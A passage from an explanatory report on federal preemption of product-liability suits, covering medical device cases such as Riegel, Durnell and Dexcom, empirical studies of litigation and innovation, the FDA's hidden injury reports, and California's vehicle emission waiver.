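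The claim about late reports has since divided the courts. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim over a Medtronic pain pump, reasoning that Arizona law already requires manufacturers to warn of dangers and that reporting to the FDA can be one way to do so. The court in *Wieder* thought New York law might allow the same theory, but rejected the family's version because they had alleged in their own complaint that the FDA had received "multitudes" of reports. Whether a patient can sue over hidden failures therefore depends partly on where the patient lives, even though the same federal preemption clause applies nationwide.

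Medtronic settled the Sprint Fidelis cases anyway, for $268 million and without admitting fault, in the same month as the appeals court's ruling. A company with a strong preemption defense may still pay to end thousands of cases, some of them in state courts, and a bill that would have revived the suits was still before Congress. But the defense very likely lowered the price. DePuy's settlement over the ASR hip, which the FDA had only cleared, was more than nine times as large. The injuries differed, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what preemption was worth.

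The case also weakens Scalia's argument that rigorous review justifies protecting approved devices. The FDA did not give the Sprint Fidelis lead the full examination he described for new devices, but the lead received the same protection.

### Drugs under the same agency

A year after *Riegel*, the Supreme Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a suit over a brand-name drug's warning. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000 and received Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. A clinician injected it directly into her arm, and some of it reached an artery. She developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid that method of injection. A jury found the warning inadequate and put her damages at $7.4 million.

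Wyeth argued that it could not strengthen a label the FDA had approved. The Court rejected this argument 6–3, because FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug add a warning on its own when it learns of a new risk and seek approval afterward. To block a suit, the company must show clear evidence that the agency would have refused the change. The Court also noted that Congress had known about drug lawsuits for decades and had never barred them, and it said the suits help uncover unknown hazards.

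Device makers are shielded from most suits over approved devices because some states were regulating devices in 1976 and Congress wrote a clause to stop them. No state had done the same for drugs. Strict federal review doesn't explain why device makers have this protection and drug makers don't, because the FDA reviews new drugs at least as strictly as devices. A new drug typically goes through three phases of human trials, the last with several hundred to several thousand people.

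Device makers with premarket approval can also strengthen some warnings before the FDA approves the change. Courts have generally held that this does not help patients who sue, because the rule only permits the company to add a warning. A state that required one would be adding to the federal requirement, which the device clause prohibits. Prescription drugs have no such clause, so the same freedom to add a warning allows suits over brand-name drugs to proceed.

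### The failed bill to reverse Riegel

Members of Congress introduced the Medical Device Safety Act in March 2009, the same week as the *Wyeth* decision. It would have added a sentence to the 1976 statute saying that the preemption clause does not affect suits for damages, and would have applied to pending cases. States would still have been unable to write their own device regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, a 2012 briefing for Congress, counts three bills in that Congress that would have reversed *Riegel*, none of which passed.

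Opponents of reversal, including device makers' trade groups, argued that products sold nationwide need national rules and that juries lack the FDA's expertise. They thought lawsuits could delay or discourage the development of lifesaving devices. They also said recalls were rare and competition would push companies to improve their products without the threat of a verdict.

Supporters answered that the FDA knows mostly what manufacturers tell it. No outsider can comment on an application for premarket approval or challenge its data. If a company discovers a danger after approval, preemption protects the company while the FDA remains unaware of it. Lawsuits can bring out such information because plaintiffs have the right to demand internal documents. Until 2004 the FDA took a similar view. Its former chief counsel, whom Ginsburg quoted, described approval and liability as each providing a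 "significant, yet distinct, layer of consumer protection". The agency then changed its position and supported Medtronic in *Riegel*.

In 2009 neither side had much evidence on how much new devices would suffer if companies could be sued. The supporters' point about information is harder to answer. A company won't lose sales to competitors over a defect that only it knows about. An expert agency also needs the facts, and in the Sprint Fidelis litigation patients alleged that Medtronic had been slow to supply them.

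### New evidence after approval

Justice Ginsburg noted in 2008 that the majority had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect appears only after approval. In June 2026 the Supreme Court answered that question for pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, relying on *Riegel*. A Missouri man who had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years said it had caused his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning.

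The pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, nearly the same wording the device statute uses. Writing for seven justices, Brett Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive". The man argued that the label could have become inadequate as new evidence appeared. Kavanaugh replied that the EPA can demand data and order changes, manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, and anyone can petition the agency and go to court if it refuses. In his view, the agency's decision was binding even though it could be changed later. He listed similar clauses in the federal laws on meat, poultry, eggs, over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and food labels, so the ruling will probably reach well beyond pesticides.

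Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She relied on a provision under which registering a pesticide is no defense to a charge of selling it with an inadequate label. The device statute has no such provision. She also noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that didn't warn that the container could leak, then penalized Monsanto the next year for selling the product with that label.

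Defense lawyers hope *Durnell* will close the remaining gap for devices. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) argues that the decision undermines both *Bausch* and *Stengel*, because Kavanaugh rejected a comparison between state and federal duties to warn as being at "far too high a level of generality". The argument is stronger against *Stengel*, where the patient's claim rested on a warning that the FDA had not required, than against *Bausch*. Bausch alleged that Stryker had violated federal manufacturing rules, whereas the Roundup suit blamed a company for using the label its regulator had approved. The majority did not say how specific a federal rule has to be before a patient can rely on its violation.

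### New kinds of device, including AI

*Lohr* and *Riegel* did not address a growing group of devices, those classified through the De Novo process. A device with no older equivalent goes automatically into Class III, even if it is not very dangerous. Congress created De Novo classification in 1997 as a way out and revised it in 2012. The manufacturer submits scientific evidence, and the FDA can place the device in Class I, or in Class II with special controls written for that type of device. Later products of the same type can then use 510(k) clearance, with the new device as the comparison. In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. Most devices that use AI still enter through ordinary clearance, which leaves patients free to sue under *Lohr* in most courts, so the preemption dispute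 concerns the most novel devices, which go through De Novo.

The leading case is about the Dexcom G6, a glucose monitor worn as a patch that sounds an alert when blood sugar falls too low. It received De Novo classification in March 2018. Katelyn Dickson, who has Type 1 diabetes, said hers gave no alert before she crashed her car at 65 miles an hour in October 2022. Emergency workers measured her blood sugar at 53 milligrams per deciliter, which is severely low. Dickson was pregnant, and Dexcom's user guide told pregnant women not to use the monitor. But her doctor, who received more than $145,000 from Dexcom between 2019 and 2022, had recommended it.

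In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.*, Judge James Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana held in July 2024 that the special controls for glucose monitors like Dexcom's were federal requirements specific to the device. The controls cover clinical testing, accuracy, data transmission and labeling, including a description of how often the monitor misses an alert. Dickson had not accused Dexcom of violating any of these controls, so Cain held that her design and labeling claims would add to the federal requirements and were preempted.

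Cain let her amend the warning claim if she could show that Dexcom had learned of new risks. She had already cited a rise in reported injuries from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023, and she now added two published analyses of such reports. In September the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana dismissed the claim for good. One analysis had appeared after her crash, and according to the other, the number of reports means little without knowing how many people use the device. Cain also found that the rule allowing manufacturers to add a warning before the FDA approves it does not cover De Novo devices. Dexcom's lighter review thus left it less free to correct its label, which helped its defense.

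Tauber (2024), a defense lawyer, welcomed *Dickson* as the first ruling to extend express preemption to a De Novo device. A federal court in California ruled similarly in another Dexcom case that August. Other courts have hesitated to find preemption. In 2021 a Georgia court could not determine whether claims over the G6 were preempted, because the FDA had not yet codified its special controls. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* describes *Desch v. Merz*, in which the court declined to find preemption because the controls were not specific enough to the device. Protection under this approach depends on how detailed the FDA's controls are.

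Tauber thinks immunity for De Novo devices is overdue. Their manufacturers must show with scientific evidence that the controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which is much closer to premarket approval than to a finding of equivalence. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predicted that the Supreme Court would probably reject preemption for these devices because of its attachment to statutory text. They argued that the Court should reject it because suits make companies bear the cost of the injuries they cause and provide a further safeguard for technologies, such as machine learning, that regulators are still learning to judge.

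*Durnell* makes their prediction less safe, since seven justices were willing to apply *Riegel* to a different agency's approvals. But preemption for De Novo devices depends on what the FDA has fixed. Premarket approval binds a company to one design, while special controls mostly set tests that any design of that type must pass, so a jury could find one monitor's alert system defective without contradicting them. The reasoning in *Dickson* is also hard to confine to De Novo devices. The same controls apply to later monitors that the FDA clears as equivalent, so their makers could claim the same protection. A Utah court had already accepted an argument of that kind in 2019 for a product cleared through 510(k). If other courts agree, preemption would spread from the few devices with premarket approval to part of the much larger group that *Lohr* left open to suits.

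## What studies found about device innovation and safety

Economists have since used FDA records, court files and patents to test some of each side's claims in the 2009 debate over reversing *Riegel*.

In theory, lawsuits can encourage or discourage innovation. A company facing claims over an old device has good reason to replace it with a safer one, because each new patient who receives the old one could sue, and customers who know about the claims may pay more for safety. But a long case costs money, takes up executives' and engineers' time, and leaves the company unsure what courts will expect of its next device.

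### New devices during and after lawsuits

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, recording when each applied to the FDA for premarket approval or 510(k) clearance in each of 2,089 product categories. They matched these applications with mass litigation, in which federal courts combine hundreds or thousands of similar suits for the stages before trial. They found about 215,000 such suits against 16 of the companies, all concerning products in 28 of the categories, so their evidence comes from a small number of very large disputes.

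In a year without litigation, a company had a 37 percent chance of applying to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During litigation, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. The drop came quickly and lasted as long as the litigation, typically about seven years. Applications returned to their earlier level by about the second year after it ended.

Other companies selling the same type of device also applied less often during the suits, but the drop was less than half as large. Neither group applied less often in other categories, even closely related ones. Defendants applied slightly more often elsewhere in the same medical specialty, which suggests that they moved staff and money there. Their patenting did not fall either, so they seem to have kept inventing while they put off selling.

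One reason for companies to wait is that lawyers for patients suing over a device may use a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective. States differ on whether a jury can hear such evidence, and defense lawyers advise caution. Galasso and Luo found that applications stayed low until the end of both short and long cases. If companies had only needed time to build something safer, applications should have started to recover during the longer cases. The time limit on combined cases that Galasso and Luo suggest might therefore bring new devices back sooner without taking away anyone's right to sue.

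Something else could have caused both the suits and the fall in applications. News of injuries, for example, can attract plaintiffs and put off buyers. Galasso and Luo had no good data on sales or press coverage, so they compared each litigated category with the same company's related categories in the same year. In the narrowest version, the drop shrank to about 10 percentage points and was only weakly significant. Some decline very likely remains, but the 40 percent estimate may be too high.

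A decline during litigation is also weak evidence about companies that nobody has sued, because the threat of a suit may affect them differently. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies of that threat. In the 1980s, large American companies that paid more for liability insurance also tended to spend more on research. After some states reduced doctors' liability, inventors there patented fewer medical devices than inventors in other states, probably because doctors who worry less about suits have less use for equipment that lowers risk. In a 2024 brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Galasso and Luo write that surprisingly little evidence supports the common belief that liability discourages innovation.

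They had found an important exception in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), which studied what happened after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont, a supplier of material for the implants. Suppliers like DuPont earned little from implants compared with what they could lose in court, and large ones withdrew from the market. The development of new implants then fell sharply in a variety of fields, although patenting of the polymers did not change.

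Galasso and Luo think something similar drove vaccine makers out of business in the 1970s and 1980s, because they earned too little to justify the risk. Protecting suppliers from suits would have kept the materials available. But the jaw implant company had no money left, so protecting DuPont alone would have left injured patients with nobody to collect from. Galasso and Luo suggest industry compensation funds as one possible response to such cases.

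### Whether later devices were safer

Galasso and Luo also asked whether litigation led to safer devices. Of the problem reports the FDA received about each device, they calculated the share that involved injury or death. They couldn't calculate injuries and deaths per patient because they had no figures on how many patients used each device. The share was about 21 percentage points lower for devices that companies introduced during litigation than for their earlier devices in the same category, and about 47 points lower for devices introduced after the litigation ended.

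This share can fall without anyone being safer. Suppose 10 of the FDA's 100 reports on a device involve injuries. If the manufacturer then files 100 more reports of minor malfunctions, the share drops from 10 percent to 5 percent, although the number of injured patients has not changed. Galasso and Luo therefore also checked the number of serious reports and found that it fell too. But that number falls when fewer patients use a device, and a well-publicized lawsuit can reduce use. Doctors may also have avoided using new devices in a litigated category on their sickest patients, who are the most likely to be harmed.

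Their second measure does not depend on how much devices are used. They searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 device patents for words about safety or failure, and classified about 6.6 percent as safety-related. During litigation, companies became more likely to file such patents in the affected fields, and these patents made up a larger share of their filings. Both returned to normal when the litigation ended. A patent that mentions safety does not guarantee a safer product. But this measure and the injury reports have different weaknesses, and both changed as one would expect if lawsuits make companies work harder on safety.

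### The Alternative Summary Reporting program

Injury reports also help determine who gets sued. Manufacturers must report serious injuries, deaths and certain device malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes most of the reports in a database. Plaintiffs' lawyers search it for devices with many problems and then look for patients. Federal law generally keeps the mandatory reports out of evidence at trial, so they are mainly useful for finding cases.

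In the 1990s the FDA received thousands of adverse event reports each month and had about 15 people to review them. In 1997, through the Alternative Summary Reporting program, it told manufacturers in 12 product categories that they could send quarterly summaries instead of a separate report on each event. Brennan (2019) recounts in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* that the FDA meant the program for "well-known and well-characterized events", and that it generally did not cover deaths. The summaries began arriving in 1999, and the program eventually grew to 102 categories. The FDA did not publish the summaries, later explaining that their format did not fit the public database.

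By June 2019, manufacturers had reported 5.8 million events through the program, according to Galasso and Luo. The public database received 8.2 million reports over the same period, so about two in every five reports were hidden from patients and their doctors. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, gives the FDA's total for the hidden reports as more than six million since 1997. In 2016 Covidien, a maker of surgical staplers, reported 84 injuries or malfunctions publicly, while nearly 10,000 went into the hidden files, according to KFF Health News. MassDevice reports that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he had "never heard anything about it".

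The journalist Christina Jewett exposed the program in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* in March 2019. The FDA ended it that June and published the reports. The agency began reviewing surgical staplers soon after the article appeared and later moved them to a stricter class. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Medical device failures bolster lawsuits and research* (2019) describes a retired doctor in Oakland, California, who decided to go ahead with a suit against Covidien after learning about the hidden reports. She thought the company might have made its staplers safer "if the information had been out there".

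Galasso and Luo used the program to test whether public information leads to lawsuits. They found that each additional thousand public reports about a company's devices in a category was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of mass litigation in that category. That is a large increase, because the average chance across all categories was only about 0.4 percent. An additional thousand hidden reports was associated with no increase.

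However, the hidden reports tended to describe milder events than the public ones, because the FDA excluded deaths and some serious injuries from the program. Those events might have led to fewer lawsuits even if the reports had been public. Galasso and Luo cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. But lawyers cannot use reports they have never seen to find clients, so secrecy probably accounts for much of the difference.

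If so, manufacturers in those 102 categories had some protection from lawsuits that neither Congress nor a court had given them. The program also bears on whether an expert agency can replace lawsuits. Patients in the Sprint Fidelis litigation blamed the manufacturer for late reporting. With staplers, however, the FDA had tens of thousands of malfunction reports from Covidien and began its safety review only after a journalist had written about them.

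### After Riegel

*Riegel* suddenly protected one group of manufacturers from suits, which let economists study the effects. Galasso and Luo compared devices with premarket approval, which the ruling covered, to cleared devices that had drawn unusually many injury reports and whose makers could still be sued. After 2008, the yearly chance that a company faced mass litigation over an approved type of device fell by about 3 percentage points relative to the cleared devices. *Riegel* reduced litigation even though plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around it by alleging manufacturing defects.

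The suits that remained seemed to discourage new products less. Before 2008, litigation over an approved device reduced the yearly chance of a new application by 12 percentage points, but Galasso and Luo found no reduction afterward. They suggest that the surviving suits were mostly about manufacturing mistakes, which give a company no reason to delay a redesign. That is plausible, but the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

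They then tried to use *Riegel* to calculate how strongly lawsuits discourage new products. If the ruling prevented suits over approved devices, and companies then introduced more of those devices, the suits had presumably been holding them back. The resulting estimate, that litigation cuts the yearly chance of a new application by 141 percentage points, is impossible if taken literally, because a probability cannot fall by more than 100 points. Similar calculations using the hidden injury reports also gave figures above 100.

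Galasso and Luo read these large figures as a sign that their main estimate of the harm to new products may be too low. A more likely explanation is that *Riegel* also changed the behavior of companies that nobody had sued. A manufacturer that no longer fears lawsuits has more reason to introduce a device, and the calculation attributes all the resulting growth to the few cases the ruling prevented. The same numbers support the more modest conclusion that, after 2008, the yearly chance that a company would apply to sell a new device in an approved category rose by about 4 percentage points compared with the high-risk cleared categories.

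In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) compared FDA approvals for high-risk types of device, whose makers *Riegel* protected, with approvals for low-risk types before and after the ruling. Approvals rose for the high-risk types relative to the low-risk types, which suggests that companies consider the risk of lawsuits when they decide what to bring to market.

More approvals could be good or bad for patients, because some of the extra devices may have been useful products that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market, while others may have carried risks that lawsuits would rightly have discouraged. Researchers cannot tell which by counting approvals. An approval can also be for a minor change. Between 1995 and 2020, companies filed 888 original applications for premarket approval and more than 38,000 supplements for changes to devices or how they are made.

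Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with medical devices after *Riegel*, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. An injured patient who cannot sue the manufacturer may well sue the doctor who chose or implanted the device. Charles Riegel's injury could have led to such a claim, since his doctor had inflated the catheter beyond the pressure on its label. If liability did shift, some of the cost of accidents may have passed to doctors, who have less control over a device's design.

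The ruling's effects are hard to measure for two reasons. Most appeals courts that had considered the question were already blocking such suits, so many companies must have expected protection before 2008, and comparing the years before and after probably understates the effect of immunity. The ruling also came in the same year as the financial crisis, which may have affected makers of expensive high-risk devices differently from makers of simpler ones.

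### When the FDA relaxed its own review

*Riegel* reduced lawsuits and left federal review in place. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases in which the FDA relaxed its review, which left some manufacturers more exposed to lawsuits. The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class once it understands the risks. Rogers collected these decisions from 1980 to 2015 and compared the reclassified devices with similar ones that stayed in their class or moved later.

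Some devices, such as soft contact lenses, moved from Class III to Class II, so new versions needed clearance instead of premarket approval. In a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, bringing a device through premarket approval cost an average of $75 million, compared with $24 million for clearance. Other devices, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I, where most products need no review before sale, and this change had different results from the first.

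| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up by at least 140 percent | Up by about 62 percent, but not significant in the preferred comparison |
| New companies entering | Up by about 600 percent, from one every ten years per device type | Up by 72 percent |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down by 32 percent |
| Severe injuries and deaths | No consistent change, with a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down by 61 to 71 percent; deaths probably down too |

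After the first kind of move, submissions of new devices rose by about 850 percent among the companies with the least FDA experience, compared with 50 percent among the most experienced. The experienced companies already knew how to get a device through the agency, and the heavier review had helped keep out competitors who did not.

The fall in prices is less certain than it looks in the table. Rogers used a language model to match devices with the medical procedures that involve them. When two human medical coders did the matching, the estimated fall was only about 13 percent. Rogers prefers the model's matches because other language models rated them as more accurate.

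Fewer patients went to the hospital after the FDA stopped reviewing a type of device, and Rogers's main explanation is liability. In the 1990s, clearance gave many manufacturers a partial defense against lawsuits, because they could argue that they had complied with federal requirements. Moving a device to Class I ended the review but also removed that defense, so the company was easier to sue and had more reason to prevent injuries.

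If this explanation is right, safety should have improved most at companies with a lot to lose, and it did. After the move to Class I, large companies' likelihood of patenting a safety feature rose by more than 150 percent, while small companies responded less. Severe injuries fell less for devices made by small companies, which, like the electric utility in Shavell's example, may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. Rogers found that the share of claims against small device companies that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply once their products were in Class I.

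The FDA moved a group of devices to Class I in 2015. Their makers had no special defense to lose by then, so the move did not expose them to more lawsuits, and Rogers found no improvement in safety. This also makes it less likely that competition or new inventions produced the earlier gains.

However, the main round of moves to Class I took place in 1998, two years after *Lohr* had allowed patients to sue over the design of cleared devices, so manufacturers may have had less protection left to lose than Rogers's explanation requires. The FDA also chose these low-risk devices partly because they caused few problems, and the average type had been involved in only one death every five years. Results for devices such as ventilator tubing are therefore weak evidence about higher-risk devices such as pacemakers.

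Rogers counted severe events without adjusting for how many people used each device. Rogers then used insurance claims to make that adjustment for 15 of the devices, and the results were similar. This is a better check than Galasso and Luo could make, but it covers only some of the 56 device types that moved to Class I in the main analysis.

The effect of loosening regulation on safety also depended on how long a type of device had existed. When a technology is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and required testing before sale can uncover some of them. After several decades, engineers have seen most of the failures and written standards to prevent them, so review adds less. Rogers estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tended to make safety worse if the type was less than about 30 years old and better if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the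 dividing line was about 63 years.

These ages are rough, and the general pattern is easier to believe than the exact figures. The Class III estimate comes from a small number of cases, and the link between age and safety in the other group largely disappears when Rogers uses the number of severe events instead of their share of all reports. More than 80 percent of Class III device types are already over 30 years old, so if Rogers is roughly right, the FDA could relax its review of many of them without hurting patients.

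Rogers would combine lighter review with a requirement that small companies carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for injuries can charge more for a dangerous device or refuse to cover it until the company fixes the problem. This would give small companies some of the incentive to make safe devices that large ones already have. It would do little for a device with premarket approval, because *Riegel* blocks most of the claims the insurance would cover.

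### The missing measure of harm

No study appears to have measured whether *Riegel* led to more injuries or deaths. Horvath, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, reports that devices may have killed up to 83,000 people and injured 1.7 million over a recent ten-year period, but that total covers devices of every kind and doesn't show how much of the harm lawsuits would have prevented. Horvath's own research is on how courts have applied an older liability shield. Horvath argues that lawsuits make manufacturers produce and disclose information about risk, and that courts are making them less likely to do so.

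Comparing injuries from approved devices before and after *Riegel* in 2008 would be difficult, partly because the Alternative Summary Reporting program kept reports out of the public database from 1999 to 2019. The program covered implants and Class III devices far more often than other products, so the database is least complete for the devices that *Riegel* affected most. Even with the hidden reports added back, a researcher would need to know how many patients had each device and find comparable devices whose makers could still be sued.

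The evidence is better on new products than on safety. Protection from lawsuits probably brought more approved devices to market, and large lawsuits delayed new devices for years, mainly in the product category being litigated. The safety evidence is indirect, but it leans against removing liability. In Galasso and Luo's data, companies did more safety research while patients were suing them, and Rogers found the largest safety gains at companies that had the most to lose in court. *Riegel* weakened the pressure from lawsuits for pacemakers, heart valves and other devices that patients cannot easily do without, and nobody knows how many injuries followed.

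## California's exemption from the 1967 preemption of car emission rules

When Congress barred states from regulating emissions from new cars in 1967, it let California seek permission to continue doing so. This makes it possible to see the effects of stricter state regulation. Medical devices allow no such comparison because, apart from a few hearing aid rules, no state kept its own safety standards for them after 1976.

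### Smog and the first state standards

Los Angeles grew quickly during and after the Second World War, and its weather often traps polluted air near the ground. In the late 1940s Los Angeles County created the country's first air pollution control district, which banned backyard incinerators and set limits for smokestacks. In 1952 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit found that cars caused much of the smog, because hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from their engines react in the air to form ozone, its main component.

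California's first emission rule for cars, in 1961, required a hose and valve that reduced the escape of unburned gases from the engine. In 1964 the state set the country's first limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in exhaust, starting with 1966 models. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a National Research Council review requested by Congress, describes a pattern in the 1960s in which California acted and the federal government followed a few years later.

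Carmakers opposed California's limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to follow. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, they began asking for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own rules.

Congress authorized national emission standards in 1965. James Quigley, an assistant secretary in the federal health department, asked senators to imagine designing engines for different laws in Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania, and said, "You would go out of your mind." The department adopted California's limits nationally for 1968 models. But Congress had not explicitly barred state standards, and by 1967 several states were preparing to adopt them. Carmakers told Congress that their manufacturing methods required a single national standard. A House committee agreed, noting that carmakers had to make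 design decisions far in advance.

Early discussions in 1967 favored barring all fifty states from setting their own car emission rules. California's members of Congress won an exception by pointing to the state's severe smog and its head start in regulating cars. They also said the rest of the country would benefit. Senator George Murphy predicted that California would "act as a testing agent" for pollution controls. The Senate committee thought carmakers could cope because they would face "only one potential variation" from the national rule.

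The statute offers a waiver to any state that had adopted its own emission standards, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966. Only California had done so, though the statute does not name it.

### The waiver and the states that copy California

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars every state from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". Courts have read this broadly. The air pollution agency for the Los Angeles area once required fleet operators to choose cleaner models when they bought or leased vehicles. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a rule for buyers counts as a standard, just as a rule for manufacturers does. States can still require owners to bring in their cars for periodic testing. They can also set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories, but only California can do so for new cars.

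To get a section 209 waiver, California first adopts a standard and determines that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA then invites comments and offers a public hearing. The U.S. Code's *State standards* provides that the EPA "shall" grant the waiver unless it finds one of the following:

- California's determination that its standards are protective enough is arbitrary and capricious.
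- California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the section of the act that governs federal car standards. In practice, the EPA asks whether carmakers can meet them in the time allowed without excessive cost. The technology need not exist yet if there is time to develop it.

These terms are much more favorable to a state than the exemption in the medical device statute, under which the FDA "may" approve a stricter state rule. Massachusetts had to persuade the FDA that its hearing aid law would benefit the public. For car emissions, a federal appeals court held in 1979 that California's standards are presumed valid and that challengers must prove otherwise. By 2006, the EPA had granted most of California's requests, though it refused a few in the early 1970s.

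In 1977 Congress gave California more freedom by requiring only that its standards be at least as strict as the federal ones overall. Until then, each California limit had to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart, which caused trouble because controlling one pollutant can make another harder to control. For most of the 1980s, California let cars emit 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, about twice the federal limit of 3.4, but set a stricter limit than the federal one on nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog.

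The waiver process has been slow even when nobody objected. In August 1990, California asked for permission to require onboard systems that detect faulty emission controls, beginning with 1994 models. The EPA agreed in October 1996. In 1999 it approved a standard for 1996 to 1998 models, after those model years had ended. California cannot enforce a standard without a waiver, so these delays left it unclear which rules would apply. The National Research Council recommended quick approval for uncontroversial requests and suggested a deadline of two years or less for the others.

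In 1977, Congress also let other states adopt California's standards, through section 177 of the act. Many states were missing the federal deadlines for clean air, and a House committee found that the ban on state car standards had become one of the reasons. A state that adopts California's standards, called a section 177 state, must use standards identical to ones for which California has a waiver. Both states must adopt the standards at least two years before the model year in which they take effect. The section 177 state does not need the EPA's approval.

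In 1990 Congress barred states from causing carmakers to build a "third vehicle", meaning one that is neither a California car nor a federal car. So carmakers have at most two sets of emission standards to design for, however many states adopt California's. An appeals court noted in 1996 that carmakers had feared 51 standards and had asked for one.

Courts had to decide what "identical" meant. New York and Massachusetts adopted California's standards in the early 1990s, and carmakers sued both. They argued, among other things, that the states also had to adopt California's cleaner gasoline, since ordinary fuel could harm the new emission controls and force a different design. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, holding that the rule on identical standards applied to vehicles and not to fuel, and that a carmaker's decision to adapt a car to local fuel or weather was a marketing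 choice.

Section 177 lets a state adopt California's emission standards but gives it no say in what California does next. After California suspended a requirement that carmakers sell electric cars, New York tried to keep its own version, which an appeals court struck down in 1998. Massachusetts tried to turn California's replacement, a set of voluntary agreements with carmakers, into binding rules, and lost in 2000. The two states' cases took seven years and produced twelve court decisions, although the provision was meant to keep things simple.

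### The catalytic converter

The federal government was the more ambitious regulator in 1970, when Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions by 90 percent for 1975 and 1976 models, from 4.1 grams per mile to 0.41 for hydrocarbons and from 34 to 3.4 for carbon monoxide. This was technology forcing, which means setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet so that industry must develop technology that can.

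The most promising technology was the catalytic converter. Exhaust passes over precious metals such as platinum and palladium, which turn pollutants into harmless gases without being used up. Engineers had found by 1959 that a catalyst could clean exhaust, but converters were not ready for wide use in the 1960s. They also needed unleaded gasoline, because the lead then common in gasoline coats the metals and stops them from working.

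Carmakers asked the EPA for the one-year delay that the 1970 law allowed. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, warned that the standards could stop car production in the United States. The EPA refused the delay in 1972, but a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider, and in April 1973 its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, gave carmakers the extra year. The interim federal limits for 1975 were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. California's were 0.9 and 9 grams, which is 40 percent lower. Ruckelshaus wanted carmakers to introduce converters in stages, starting in California, where a failure would affect only part of the national market.

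Carmakers met California's limits by putting catalytic converters on their 1975 models, and car production did not stop. The federal standards also required essentially every new car to have one by the mid-1970s, according to *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023).

The original federal targets nevertheless took effect long after the one-year delay ended. The federal limit for hydrocarbons reached 0.41 grams in 1980, and the limit for carbon monoxide reached 3.4 grams in 1981, five and six years after the first deadline. California's hydrocarbon limit reached 0.41 grams in 1977. California was also the first market for the three-way catalyst, a converter that removes nitrogen oxides as well. Some California cars had one by 1977, and all new California models did by 1980. Federal limits required similar technology a year later.

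Congress set the 90 percent target, so the catalytic converter is weaker evidence than some claim that states innovate when Congress lets them. California's separate standard let the federal government try the technology there first, and the state then went ahead with its own standards while federal deadlines were postponed.

### Cleaner gasoline cars and the electric car mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, adopted low-emission vehicle standards that limited the average emissions of the cars each company sold. The limit fell every year from 1994 to 2003. A company could choose which models to make cleaner, and it could sell credits to other companies if it beat its target.

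Carmakers said they could not meet these standards in the time available. The board expected them to use electrically heated converters, because a modern car emits most of its pollution just after it starts, while the converter is still cold. Carmakers instead developed materials that could withstand more heat, which let them put an ordinary converter closer to the engine, where it warms up faster. The board's wrong guess did not matter because its rule limited emissions and left the choice of technology to carmakers. Gasoline cars came close to zero exhaust emissions, which neither the industry nor the regulators had expected.

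The zero-emission vehicle mandate was part of the same program. It required zero-emission cars to make up 2 percent of each large carmaker's California sales in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. Any technology could qualify, but the board acknowledged that only battery-powered cars were candidates at the time. It believed that Los Angeles could not meet federal air quality standards in the long run without zero-emission cars, and that nobody would develop them unless the state required it.

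The board badly underestimated the cost. In 1990 it expected electric cars to cost about the same as other cars by 2000, apart from $1,350 for the batteries. Its estimate of the extra cost rose to between $5,000 and $10,000 in 1994 and to about $20,000 in 2000. That year a panel of battery experts found that the best available battery would cost at least $9,500 and take a car only 70 to 100 miles.

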